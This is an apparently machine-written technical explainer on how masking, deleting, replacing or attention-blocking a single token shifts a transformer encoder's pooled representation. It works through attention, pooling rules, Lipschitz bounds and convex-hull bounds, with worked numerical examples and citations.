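# How changing one token moves the pooled representation of a transformer encoder

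## How does an encoder turn many tokens into one vector?

A transformer encoder is a neural network that processes a whole sequence of tokens at once and produces one vector for each token. Tokens are words, pieces of words or, in vision models, small patches of an image. Many applications need a single vector for the whole input, so a final step called pooling reduces the token vectors to one pooled representation. A classifier can map that vector to a label, and a search engine can compare it with the vectors of other texts.

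*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that produces the translation. For *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) kept only the encoder and trained it on books and Wikipedia, mainly by hiding some tokens and having the network predict them from the rest. Each position in an encoder can draw on every other position, to its left and right, while a decoder position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The sizes used below are those of BERT-base, the smaller BERT model, which has 12 layers, 12 attention heads in each layer, and vectors of 768 numbers.

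### From a sentence to vectors

A tokeniser first splits a sentence into entries from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces. In "my dog is hairy", an example from Devlin and colleagues, all four words stay whole, but "flightless" would become "flight" and "less", with a mark on "less" to show that it continues a word. The tokeniser then adds a special classification token, the CLS token, at the front and a separator token at the end. The example sentence therefore has $n = 6$ tokens, with the CLS token at position 1 and "hairy" at position 5.

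Each token then gets a starting vector, which is the sum of three learned vectors:

$$x_j = e_j + g_j + p_j$$

Here $e_j$ is the vocabulary entry for the token at position $j$, $g_j$ marks whether the token belongs to the first or second sentence of a pair, and $p_j$ depends only on the position. The network needs $p_j$ because attention by itself ignores order. Without it, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would enter the first layer as the same collection of vectors. Vaswani and colleagues used fixed sine and cosine waves for the positions and found that learned position vectors gave nearly identical results.

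### One encoder layer

A layer has two parts: an attention step, which mixes information across positions, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position by itself. Attention starts with three learned matrices that turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_j = W^Q x_j, \qquad k_j = W^K x_j, \qquad v_j = W^V x_j$$

The names come from information retrieval, as Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich (2024), in *The Credibility Transformer*, explain: the query is like a search term, the keys are like the documents it might match, and the values are like the contents of those documents. In BERT-base each of these vectors has $d_k = 64$ numbers. (Many implementations also add a constant bias vector to each projection. The formulas here leave it out.)

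Suppose the layer is updating position $t$. It scores every position $j$ by comparing the query of $t$ with the key of $j$. The score is the logit:

$$s_j = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the logits from growing with $d_k$. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product is a sum of $d_k$ terms that each have variance 1, so it has variance $d_k$ and a typical size of $\sqrt{d_k}$. With $d_k = 64$, that is 8. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so a gap of 8 between two of them would make one weight about 3,000 times the other. After the division, the typical gap is nearer 1 and the ratio nearer 2.7. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the undivided scores would push the softmax into regions where its gradient almost vanishes, which makes training hard.

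Softmax turns the logits into attention weights, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} e^{s_m}}, \qquad o = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j v_j$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. They also depend on $t$, so the full notation would be $\alpha_{tj}$, but we omit the $t$ because we consider only one position.

For example, suppose the CLS position gives logits of 0 to the CLS token, "my", "is" and the separator, 1 to "dog" and 2 to "hairy". The weights are then 0.52 for "hairy", 0.19 for "dog" and 0.07 for each of the other four. If "hairy" is replaced with a word whose logit is 0, the weight on "dog" rises to 0.35, even though its logit is still 1, because the weights must sum to one.

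One average can blur together things that the network would do better to keep apart. A layer therefore runs several heads in parallel, each with its own three matrices, then joins their outputs end to end and multiplies by one more learned matrix, the output projection:

$$a_t = W^O \left[\, o^{(1)};\, o^{(2)};\, \dots;\, o^{(H)} \,\right]$$

In BERT-base the 12 heads of 64 numbers make up the full 768.

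The layer then adds $a_t$ to the vector that position $t$ already had, which is the residual connection, and normalises the sum:

$$y_t = \mathrm{LN}(x_t + a_t), \qquad \mathrm{LN}(u) = \gamma \odot \frac{u - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) proposed this operation in *Layer Normalization* to stabilise training. It takes the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over the numbers within one vector, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies element-wise ($\odot$) by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives $10^{-6}$ as a typical value. Leaving aside $\epsilon$, the gain and the bias, the vectors (1, 3) and (10, 30) both become (−1, 1), so normalisation discards the overall scale of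 its input. The squares of the $d$ normalised numbers average to one, which fixes the vector's length at $\sqrt{d}$, about 27.7 when $d = 768$.

Last comes the feed-forward network, with its own residual connection and normalisation:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(y) = W_2\, \phi(W_1 y + b_1) + b_2, \qquad x_t' = \mathrm{LN}\big(y_t + \mathrm{FFN}(y_t)\big)$$

In BERT-base, $W_1$ expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 and $W_2$ reduces them back to 768. A non-linear function $\phi$ comes between the two. The original transformer uses ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and BERT uses GELU, a smoother variant. Some other transformers normalise before each step instead of after it, an arrangement called Pre-LN.

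The vectors $x_1', \dots, x_n'$ are the input to the next layer, which repeats the procedure with different matrices. Only attention moves information from one position to another. The residual connection, the normalisation and the feed-forward network each work on one position at a time, so an edit to "hairy" can affect the vector at "dog", or at the CLS token, only through attention.

### Pooling

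We write $h_1, \dots, h_n$ for the vectors after the last layer and $z$ for the pooled vector. *Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the common pooling rules. The last column of the table shows the result of each rule on a toy output of three vectors, $h_1 = (1, 4)$, $h_2 = (3, 0)$ and $h_3 = (5, 2)$.

| Rule | Pooled vector | Toy result |
|---|---|---|
| CLS | $z = h_1$ | (1, 4) |
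| Mean | $z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j h_j$ | (3, 2) |
| Sum | $z = \sum_j h_j$ | (9, 6) |
| Max | $z_c = \max_j h_{j,c}$ for each coordinate $c$ | (5, 4) |

Max pooling works on each coordinate separately, so its result may not match any single token's vector. Here, the 5 comes from $h_3$ and the 4 from $h_1$. There are many other pooling rules. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark for decoder-only models, defines 19, including an average that weights each token by the attention it receives.

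Which rule gives the more useful vector depends a good deal on training. Devlin and colleagues warn that BERT's CLS vector is not a meaningful sentence representation until the model is fine-tuned. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) compared similarity scores from untuned BERT with reference ratings on seven sets of sentence pairs, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement in rank. The CLS vector averaged 29.19 and the mean of all output vectors 54.81. A plain average of GloVe vectors, an older kind of word vector that ignores context, scored higher than both at 61.32. Their own fine-tuned models used the mean by default and scored around 75. CLS pooling remains a common choice for classification, though *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work that finds it suboptimal because the CLS vector loses context held in other tokens and earlier layers. The quality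 of a rule's vectors does not show how strongly they respond to an edit.

The CLS token's starting vector $x_1$ is the sum of the CLS entry, the first-sentence marker and the vector for position 1, all of which are the same for every input. Any difference between the final CLS vectors of two inputs must therefore come through attention. In the first layer, the CLS query $q_1$ is also constant, so the logit of "hairy" at position 5 does not depend on the other words, although its attention weight does. From the second layer on, the CLS query depends on the input, so this no longer holds.

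Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Layers Provably Solve Single-Location Regression*, show the effect in a small experiment. They built synthetic texts of two sentences, labelled each text by the sentiment of the second sentence, and trained a linear classifier on the CLS vector at successive depths of a pretrained transformer. The classifier's accuracy was 50 per cent, or chance level, on the starting vectors and high on those from the hidden layers. The information that attention brings into the CLS vector also depends on the training objective. BERT was also trained to judge whether one sentence follows another, and *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that the CLS vector gathers most of its context from the tokens around the junction between the two sentences.

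### The size of a change

A Lipschitz constant measures how strongly a function can magnify a difference between two inputs. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ if $K$ is the smallest number for which

$$\|f(u) - f(v)\| \le K\, \|u - v\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs $u$ and $v$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is ordinary Euclidean length. For $f(x) = 3x$, the inputs 2 and 2.5 are 0.5 apart and the outputs 6 and 7.5 are 1.5 apart, so $K = 3$. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, review the theory for neural networks. ReLU has constant 1. Softmax has constant 1/2, where some earlier papers had put it at 1. When one function feeds another, the constant of the whole is at most the product of the two constants, which makes it easy to write down a bound for a deep network and rather hard to write down a tight one.

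*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Similarly, the function $x^2$ gets steeper without limit along the whole number line, but between −5 and 5 its Lipschitz constant is 10. A trained encoder has a finite vocabulary and a finite number of positions, so its starting vectors are bounded, and normalisation bounds the inputs to every later layer. Attention therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant on these inputs, though it may be large.

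The problem can now go into one formula. Let $X$ be an input and $X^{(i)}$ the same input after an edit to token $i$ alone, whether someone masks it, deletes it or replaces it. The shift of the pooled vector is

$$\Delta_i = z\big(X^{(i)}\big) - z(X)$$

and the question is how large $\|\Delta_i\|$ can be, how large it usually is, and what determines it. If the map from starting vectors to $z$ has Lipschitz constant $K$, and the edit turns $x_i$ into $\tilde{x}_i$ and leaves the other starting vectors alone, then $\|\Delta_i\| \le K \|\tilde{x}_i - x_i\|$. That is a correct answer, but for a real encoder $K$ may be so large that the bound is useless.

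Several groups need a better estimate of how far changing one token moves the pooled vector. Some explain a classifier's prediction by masking one word at a time and measuring each word's importance by the change in the output, so they need to know how much masking any word would move the vector. Others want predictions to stay the same when a synonym replaces a word. They can't require every shift to be small, because in the sentiment task of Marion and colleagues, changing one token reverses the correct label. People who compare sentence embeddings depend directly on distances between pooled vectors. Reimers and Gurevych cut the search for the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences from about 65 hours to about 5 seconds by computing one vector per sentence and comparing vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is twice the difference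 between 1 and their cosine, so a one-word edit that moves a sentence's vector by 0.1 leaves it with a cosine of 0.995 to the original.

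## What counts as changing a token?

Researchers use the word "masking" for several different operations. In BERT's pretraining, it means replacing a word with a special vocabulary entry, [MASK]. In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026), it means setting a token's vector to zero while keeping the sequence length. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses it both for excluding a token from the softmax and for overwriting a token's vector with that of a nearby token. Masking the same token in the same sentence can shift the pooled representation a lot under one of these operations and not at all under another.

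### Five edits

In the earlier example, "my dog is hairy", "hairy" is at position 5 and the separator is at position 6. Three of the five edits change the input. Replacing "hairy" with [MASK] swaps one vocabulary entry for another and keeps the position vector, so the starting vector moves by the difference between the two entries. Replacing it with "brown" has the same kind of effect, if the new word is a single word piece. "Flightless" would take up two tokens and move the separator to position 7. Deleting "hairy" removes its vector and moves the separator from position 6 to position 5, so the separator's starting vector changes too.

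The other two edits leave the input unchanged and alter the attention step. Blocking attention sets the logit of "hairy" to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The softmax then divides all the weight among the other five tokens, so the CLS position's weight on "dog" rises from 0.19 to 0.40. Value zeroing keeps all six weights the same and replaces only the value vector of "hairy" with the zero vector.

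| Edit to token $i$ | Key at $i$ | Value at $i$ | Query at $i$ | Other tokens' positions | Sequence length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with [MASK] | changes | changes | changes | stay | stays |
| Replace with another word | changes | changes | changes | stay | stays |
| Delete | disappears | disappears | disappears | later tokens move up by one | falls by one |
| Block attention | stays, unused | stays, unused | stays | stay | stays |
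| Zero the value | stays | becomes zero | stays | stay | stays |

The table describes the layer in which the edit first acts. By the next layer, the vectors at other positions have changed too, so their queries, keys and values also change.

Blocking attention to "hairy" in every layer comes close to deleting it. The other positions compute what they would have computed after a deletion, except that the separator keeps its old position vector. Position 5, however, still attends to the other tokens and produces an output vector. CLS pooling ignores that vector, but mean pooling includes it unless the pooling step excludes the blocked position.

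Whether the Lipschitz bound $\|\Delta_i\| \le K\|\tilde{x}_i - x_i\|$ applies also depends on the edit. It covers both kinds of replacement but not deletion, which changes other starting vectors and the number of them. It also doesn't cover blocked attention or zeroed values, because these edits change the function, not its input. The starting vector stays the same, so the right-hand side would be zero, but the output can still move a great deal.

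### Blocking a token and zeroing its value

Suppose all six tokens have the same value vector $v$. The head's output at the CLS position is then $v$, since the weights sum to one. If we block attention to "hairy", the remaining weights still sum to one, so the output is still $v$. If we zero the value of "hairy" instead, its weight of 0.52 multiplies a zero vector and the output drops to $0.48v$. We would conclude from blocking that "hairy" makes no difference, but from zeroing that it supplies more than half of the output.

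Blocking a token can also change the output when zeroing its value does not. If the value of "hairy" is already zero, zeroing it changes nothing, but blocking "hairy" multiplies every other weight, and therefore the output, by 2.1.

Something close to this second case occurs in trained networks. Lu and colleagues studied CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer that represents an image as 256 patches and a CLS token. In each image two or three patches become attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of attention from all positions, and their value vectors are then much smaller than average. The paper defines two operations for studying them:

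$$\text{masking: } \alpha_j \to \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{m \ne i} e^{s_m}}, \qquad \text{sinking: } \alpha_j \to \alpha_j \qquad (j \ne i)$$

Masking and sinking both set the attention weight of token $i$ to zero. Sinking gives the same output as setting the token's value vector to zero. Masking blocks attention to the token and multiplies each remaining weight by $1/(1-\alpha_i)$, where $\alpha_i$ is the token's weight before masking. This factor is nearly 1 for a token that receives little attention and 10 for an attention sink with a weight of 0.9.

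When Lu and colleagues removed the sinks one after another, other patches became new sinks under both operations. But a masked sink received no attention, while a sunk one kept a smaller but notable share because it remained in the softmax. The two edits therefore leave later layers in different states.

The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. The researchers overwrote sink patches with the nearest ordinary patch. Doing this before the sinks had formed had no effect on image retrieval, because other patches became sinks instead. Soon after the sinks had formed, overwriting both them and their potential substitutes did considerable harm. Overwriting in the final layers improved retrieval. On the COCO set of captioned images, the share of captions for which CLIP ranked the right image first rose from 35.33 to 37.47 per cent.

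*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) measures how much one position uses another token when it builds its output. Its method, Value Zeroing, sets the token's value vector to zero in every head of one layer, runs the rest of that layer as usual, and takes the cosine distance between the old and new output vectors. It ranks tokens by these distances. The paper argues for zeroing the value vector because changing the token's input vector would also change its query and key, and so the attention weights. The new output would then reflect a different pattern of mixing from the one we wanted to explain. In the earlier example, replacing "hairy" raised the weight on "dog", so part of the change in the output came from "dog", even though the content of "dog" had not changed.

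The weakness of Value Zeroing is that it creates a state that no real input produces. A token's key and value come from the same vector, so no word has the key of "hairy" and a value of zero. In BERT-base, the value matrices of the 12 heads stack into one 768 by 768 matrix. If that matrix is invertible and we ignore biases, only a zero vector has a zero value in every head, and normalisation keeps a token's vector away from zero. The rest of the layer was trained on averages whose weights sum to one, but here it receives a sum whose weights add up to 0.48.

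Attention sinks partly answer this objection, since trained transformers do put large weights on small values, at least for a few tokens. A second objection, which seems harder to answer, is that a zero value need not mean "no information". If all the values in a head share a large common part, zeroing one of them removes its portion of that common part along with whatever was specific to the word, as happened when all six values were equal.

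Which operation is valid depends on what we want to measure. Blocking attention shows what the head would have produced without access to "hairy", and value zeroing shows how much of the sum it actually produced came from "hairy".

### Scaling a vector towards zero

A further option is to shrink the token's input vector, but even setting it to zero doesn't remove the token from attention. Without biases, a zero vector has a zero key and therefore a logit of 0, which in the example sentence still gives the token an attention weight of 0.13. For a token whose logit was −2, shrinking the vector would increase its share of attention. In an encoder that normalises the vector before the first attention step, scaling it by 0.25 would do almost nothing, because normalisation discards scale.

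Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, used this kind of scaling to explain a classifier of DNA sequences. They trained a second network to give each token a number between 0 and 1, then multiplied the token's embedding by that number, which changes the embedding's length but not its direction. Unlike a swap to [MASK], this edit can be made by degrees, so ordinary gradient-based training can adjust it.

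Berman and colleagues' method requires a fully masked sequence to produce roughly equal probabilities for all classes. With mean pooling it didn't, because the classifier averaged the output vectors of about 250 tokens, and each position still contributed a vector even though its input had shrunk to zero. They had to apply the same mask values again, to the output vectors just before averaging. They report that a classifier that reads the CLS output doesn't need this step. They show the failure in only one DNA model, but the mechanism is general, since an edit at the input doesn't remove a position from the average.

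### The learned vector for [MASK]

[MASK] is a vocabulary entry with its own learned vector, not a neutral blank. During pretraining, the encoder learns to put enough information at the [MASK] position to predict the hidden word. After we mask "hairy", position 5 therefore roughly encodes which words would fit there.

Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, found that this job takes up room of its own. They ran a pretrained 12-layer RoBERTa-base, a model with BERT's architecture and 768 dimensions, on text of 5 million tokens. They ran it once with a random 15 per cent of the tokens masked, as in pretraining, and once with the text intact. For each layer they collected all the token vectors in a matrix and computed its effective rank, the smallest number of dimensions that captures 90 per cent of the variance:

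$$\mathrm{rank}_{0.9}(H) = \min\left\{ k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i} \sigma_i^2} \ge 0.9 \right\}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th largest singular value of the matrix, and its square measures the variance along one direction. The intact text had a lower effective rank in almost every layer, and the gap was wider in the deeper layers. The [MASK] vectors varied along directions in which the vectors for real words hardly varied. BERT's original recipe, which leaves a tenth of the chosen tokens unchanged and replaces another tenth with random words, also produced a notable gap.

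The paper offers a proof that some such gap must exist. All [MASK] vectors start as the same entry plus a position vector, so they span few dimensions at the input. They must span many at the output to predict many different words. If the [MASK] vectors always stayed within the space of the real-word vectors, repeated attention would push both groups towards a single direction, and the [MASK] vectors could not span enough dimensions. The argument leaves out the residual connections and the feed-forward networks, so I would put more weight on the experiments.

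In one of these, Meng and colleagues pretrained an encoder that never receives [MASK]. A small extra network, which they discard after pretraining, predicts the hidden words. The average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, rose from 85.2 for their own RoBERTa to 86.1, and the share of exactly correct answers on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test, rose from 78.3 to 81.1 per cent. Adding the extra network while still feeding [MASK] to the encoder gave 85.1 on GLUE, so the extra network doesn't explain the gain. Filling the masked positions with random real words also gave 85.1. Random words avoid the special dimensions but give the encoder worse context to learn from.

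In a one-token edit, [MASK] probably moves the vector at position 5 partly in directions where a real substitute would barely move it. A synonym and a [MASK] could then produce shifts of equal length in quite different directions. Meng and colleagues measured token vectors, so the share of a pooled shift that lies in these directions is an open question.

### Masked inputs and the training data

The standard objection to explaining predictions by removing words is that the edited input is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a BERT model fine-tuned to label single words as positive or negative, where each prediction is explained by masking the word. The edited input is then always a lone [MASK]. The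 training data has no label for this input, so the model's prediction for it depends on things like the random seed. Every word's importance score is a comparison with that arbitrary prediction.

The objection is to using the size of the shift $\Delta_i$ as a measure of what the model learned about the word. The shift itself is still a fact about the encoder, because for one trained model only the edit can have caused it.

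Hase and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base with ten random seeds each on SNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and SST-2 (classifying the sentiment of film reviews). They removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens in five ways and compared the loss of accuracy. Blocking attention to the tokens and replacing them with [MASK] lowered accuracy least. For BERT on SST-2, zeroing the embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than [MASK] did. For RoBERTa on the same task, deletion lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did. For the CLS token, these two edits differ only in the positions of the remaining tokens, so renumbering probably explains the gap.

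The worst method averaged predictions over plausible words that another model had filled in, and it often scored more than 10 points below the best. I doubt this shows that the inputs were unnatural. A plausible word can carry evidence for the wrong label, and we can't tell from accuracy whether misleading evidence or strange input caused the errors.

Training can remove most of these differences. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training example with most of its tokens removed. Accuracy on edited inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, the gaps between the edits almost vanished, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 0.7 points on average. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 datasets, leaving half of each batch intact and masking the other half at random rates from 0 to 100 per cent. They point out that pretraining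 usually masks only 12 or 15 per cent of the tokens, and that ordinary fine-tuning is likely to erase what the model learned about [MASK]. An eight-token input with one [MASK] is therefore close to what BERT was pretrained on, but out of distribution for the same model after fine-tuning on intact text.

Papers from 2026 still disagree about when [MASK] is a neutral replacement for a token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) changes "He is a green hand" to "He is a [MASK] hand" and claims that this removes the meaning of "green" without the out-of-distribution artefacts that zero or average vectors would introduce. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same claim conditional on how the model was trained. Its model learned to predict masked tokens at every position, so [MASK] came to stand for missing information. In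 a model trained only to predict the next token, [MASK] has no such meaning. This condition seems right to me, so we can't assume that [MASK] is neutral in a model that never trained on it.

Vision models have the same problem. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches flips the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. How the patches are removed matters here too. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that dropping patches from a vision transformer's sequence distorts its predictions less than blacking out their pixels.

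Sridhar and colleagues measured the distortion by comparing how often each class is predicted on edited and on clean inputs, and found that it grows with the fraction of the input removed. Editing one token in a long input should therefore cause little distortion. To correct the distortion without changing the network, they fitted a linear map plus a constant to its class scores, so that predictions on edited inputs match those on clean ones. This often worked as well as retraining or better, which suggests that much of the distortion is a consistent shift that a simple correction can undo. However, their measure compares only class frequencies over a whole dataset, so a classifier could score perfectly on it and still mislabel individual scans.

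## How far can one attention layer move its output?

We can bound the change in a single attention head's output much more tightly than the Lipschitz bound does for a whole encoder. The head's output is a weighted average, which can't move far if the term that changes has little weight both before and after the edit. The derivation assumes that the edit doesn't change the head's query. In the first layer, this holds at every position except the edited one, as long as the edit doesn't renumber the other tokens. The CLS position is the simplest case, since its first-layer query is the same for every input.

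### The hull of the values

The weights in the output $o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$ are positive and sum to one, so the output lies in the convex hull of the value vectors, the set of all their weighted averages. The hull of two vectors is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is usually a triangle. *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) describes the hull as a cage that no output can leave, whatever the query and keys are. It treats this constraint as a handicap and reports that networks became less sensitive to their training settings without it. Here the constraint is useful because it limits how far an edit can move the output.

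*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision transformer DINO, proves the converse, that one head can produce every point of the hull if some query gives the required weights. In practice, though, softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the output can approach a corner of the hull but not reach it. A query of 64 numbers also can't produce every pattern of weights when there are more than 65 tokens.

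The relevant measure is the hull's diameter, the largest distance between any two of its points. This equals $D$, the largest distance between two value vectors. If every value vector lies within $D$ of some point, then so does every weighted average of them. Since the value vectors all lie within $D$ of each other, every weighted average lies within $D$ of every value vector. Applying the same fact with a weighted average as the point shows that no two averages are more than $D$ apart.

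The rest of the derivation uses a small example with four tokens. Their values are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, the corners of a square, and their weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The output is $(0.2, 0.2)$, and $D = 2$, the distance between opposite corners. We will edit the first token.

### Three exact shifts

We can split the output into the edited token $i$ and everything else:

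$$o = \alpha_i v_i + (1-\alpha_i)\, r, \qquad r = \frac{\sum_{j \ne i} e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_{m \ne i} e^{s_m}}$$

The vector $r$ is the average of the other values, with their weights scaled up to sum to one. It is also the head's output when token $i$ is blocked. In the example, $r = (-0.33, 0.33)$.

The formula for $r$ contains neither the logit $s_i$ nor the value $v_i$, so changing token $i$'s key or value does not change $r$. If a replacement has the value $v_i'$ and receives the weight $\beta_i$, the new output is $\beta_i v_i' + (1-\beta_i) r$, and subtracting the old output gives the shift. The other two edits are special cases of this replacement. Blocking attention sets $\beta_i = 0$, while zeroing the value sets $v_i' = 0$ and keeps the old weight, so $\beta_i = \alpha_i$.

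$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{replacement:} \quad & \Delta o = \beta_i (v_i' - r) - \alpha_i (v_i - r) \\
\text{blocked attention:} \quad & \Delta o = \alpha_i (r - v_i) \\
\text{zeroed value:} \quad & \Delta o = -\alpha_i v_i
\end{aligned}
$$

These formulas explain why blocking and zeroing gave different results for "hairy" when all six values were equal. There $r = v_i$, so only zeroing shifts the output. More generally, the shift from blocking depends on how the token's value differs from the other tokens' values, while the shift from zeroing depends on how it differs from the origin. Adding the same vector to every value therefore changes the shift from zeroing but not the shift from blocking.

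The blocking formula is well known in work on a different problem. A language model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache, which grows with every token. Eviction methods save memory by dropping some entries, and for a single head, dropping an entry is the same as blocking attention to it. Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, prove that evicting token $i$ moves the output by

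$$\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\, \|o - v_i\|$$

Removing token $i$ moves the attention output $o$ by a distance of $\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\|o - v_i\|$, where $\alpha_i$ is the token's attention weight and $v_i$ is its value vector. If $r$ is the output after removal, with the remaining weights rescaled to sum to 1, this distance equals $\alpha_i \|r - v_i\|$, because $o - v_i = (1-\alpha_i)(r - v_i)$. *DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026) gives the shift as a vector, for any number of tokens evicted at once, and notes that equivalent formulas had appeared before. *PeekKV* (2026) states the one condition, $\alpha_i < 1$, which softmax always satisfies when there is at least one other token.

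Eviction researchers use the formula because attention weights alone are a poor guide to which tokens matter. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes a token as important only if it "receives non-negligible attention and its value meaningfully differs" from the output. Goel and colleagues tested this on H2O, an eviction method that ranks tokens by accumulated attention. Including the value vectors in the ranking improved H2O's results on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, by more than 30 per cent. The experiment supports the ranking but not the exact size of any single shift, because the models were decoders and lost many tokens at once.

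### A bound for replacement

The shift formula for a replacement needs the new value and the positions of all the others. A simpler bound needs only two weights and a diameter:

$$\|\Delta o\| \le \max(\alpha_i, \beta_i)\, D$$

Here $D$ must cover the new value $v_i'$ as well as the old ones. The proof takes two cases. If the new weight is at least as large as the old one, we can rearrange the shift as

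$$\Delta o = \alpha_i (v_i' - v_i) + (\beta_i - \alpha_i)(v_i' - r)$$

The points $v_i$, $v_i'$ and $r$ all lie in the hull, so each difference in brackets has length at most $D$. The total is then at most $\alpha_i D + (\beta_i - \alpha_i) D = \beta_i D$. If the new weight is smaller, the rearrangement is

$$\Delta o = \beta_i (v_i' - v_i) + (\alpha_i - \beta_i)(r - v_i)$$

and the same step gives at most $\alpha_i D$.

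The result also follows without algebra. The other tokens have a total weight of $1-\alpha_i$ before the edit and $1-\beta_i$ after it, always in the same proportions. The smaller of these totals appears in both averages, so it cancels when we subtract them. Only the remaining share of the weight, $\max(\alpha_i, \beta_i)$, can contribute to the shift, and the average over that share can move by at most the width of the hull. Bounding the two terms of the original shift formula separately would give $(\alpha_i + \beta_i) D$, which is up to twice as large.

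For blocked attention, where $\beta_i = 0$, the bound is a special case of a published one. Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, study attention that keeps the $k$ largest weights and drops the rest. They prove that if the dropped tokens had total weight $\tau$, the output moves by at most $\tau$ times the largest distance between a dropped value and a kept one. They state this for the tokens with the lowest weights, but their proof doesn't depend on the order, so the bound also holds when any single token is dropped. If no value is longer than $C$, no two values are more than $2C$ apart, and the bound becomes $2C\tau$. *ForesightKV* (2026) gives a similar bound, proportional to the evicted weight. These bounds contain no $\beta_i$ because they only cover removing tokens, but extending them to replacement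 is elementary.

$D$ should be computed from the replacement word as well as the original sentence. The convex hull of six value vectors has at most five dimensions in a 64-dimensional space, so a new word's value vector will almost always lie outside it. A replacement can therefore move the output to a point that no reweighting of the original words could reach.

### The new token's weight

The new weight depends on the old weight and on the change in the logit, $\delta = s_i' - s_i$:

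$$\beta_i = \frac{\alpha_i e^{\delta}}{1 - \alpha_i + \alpha_i e^{\delta}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \ln\frac{\beta_i}{1-\beta_i} = \ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + \delta$$

The second form shows that adding $\delta$ to the token's logit multiplies its odds, the ratio of its weight to the other tokens' total weight, by $e^\delta$. The table gives the new weight for three old weights.

| Old weight $\alpha_i$ | $\delta = -2$ | $\delta = 2$ | $\delta = 5$ |
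|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.069 | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.451 | 0.943 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.831 | 0.990 |

The old weight is thus enough to bound the effect of blocking a token, but it is very little help in bounding the effect of replacing one. In "my dog is hairy", the CLS position gives "my" a weight of 0.07, so blocking "my" can move the output by at most $0.07D$. If we replace "my" with a word whose logit is 5 instead of 0, the new word takes 92 per cent of the weight and the bound rises to $0.92D$. As $\delta$ grows further, $\beta_i$ approaches 1, the output approaches $v_i'$, and the original sentence contributes almost nothing.

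Searching for fragile tokens by their attention weights can miss some, because a word that the head ignores may be safe to remove and still be the best place to insert something disruptive. If a replacement lowers the logit, the old weight is larger than the new one, and the bound is the same as for blocking, except that the new value may change $D$.

At the CLS position in the first layer, the logit of a word piece depends only on the piece and its position, so we can find the worst case by direct computation. We could compute the logit for every vocabulary entry at every position, and the largest logit at position $i$ would give the largest possible $\beta_i$. Masking requires no search because [MASK] has the same logit at a given position in every sentence.

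The location of a token's key can also limit the token's attention weight. Williams (2024), in *Stolen Attention in Transformers*, looks at the convex hull of the keys rather than the values. If the new token's key lies in the convex hull of the other keys, it is a weighted average of them, and its logit is the same weighted average of their logits. For any query, some other token therefore has a logit at least as high. The new token's weight can't exceed that token's weight, so it can't exceed one half.

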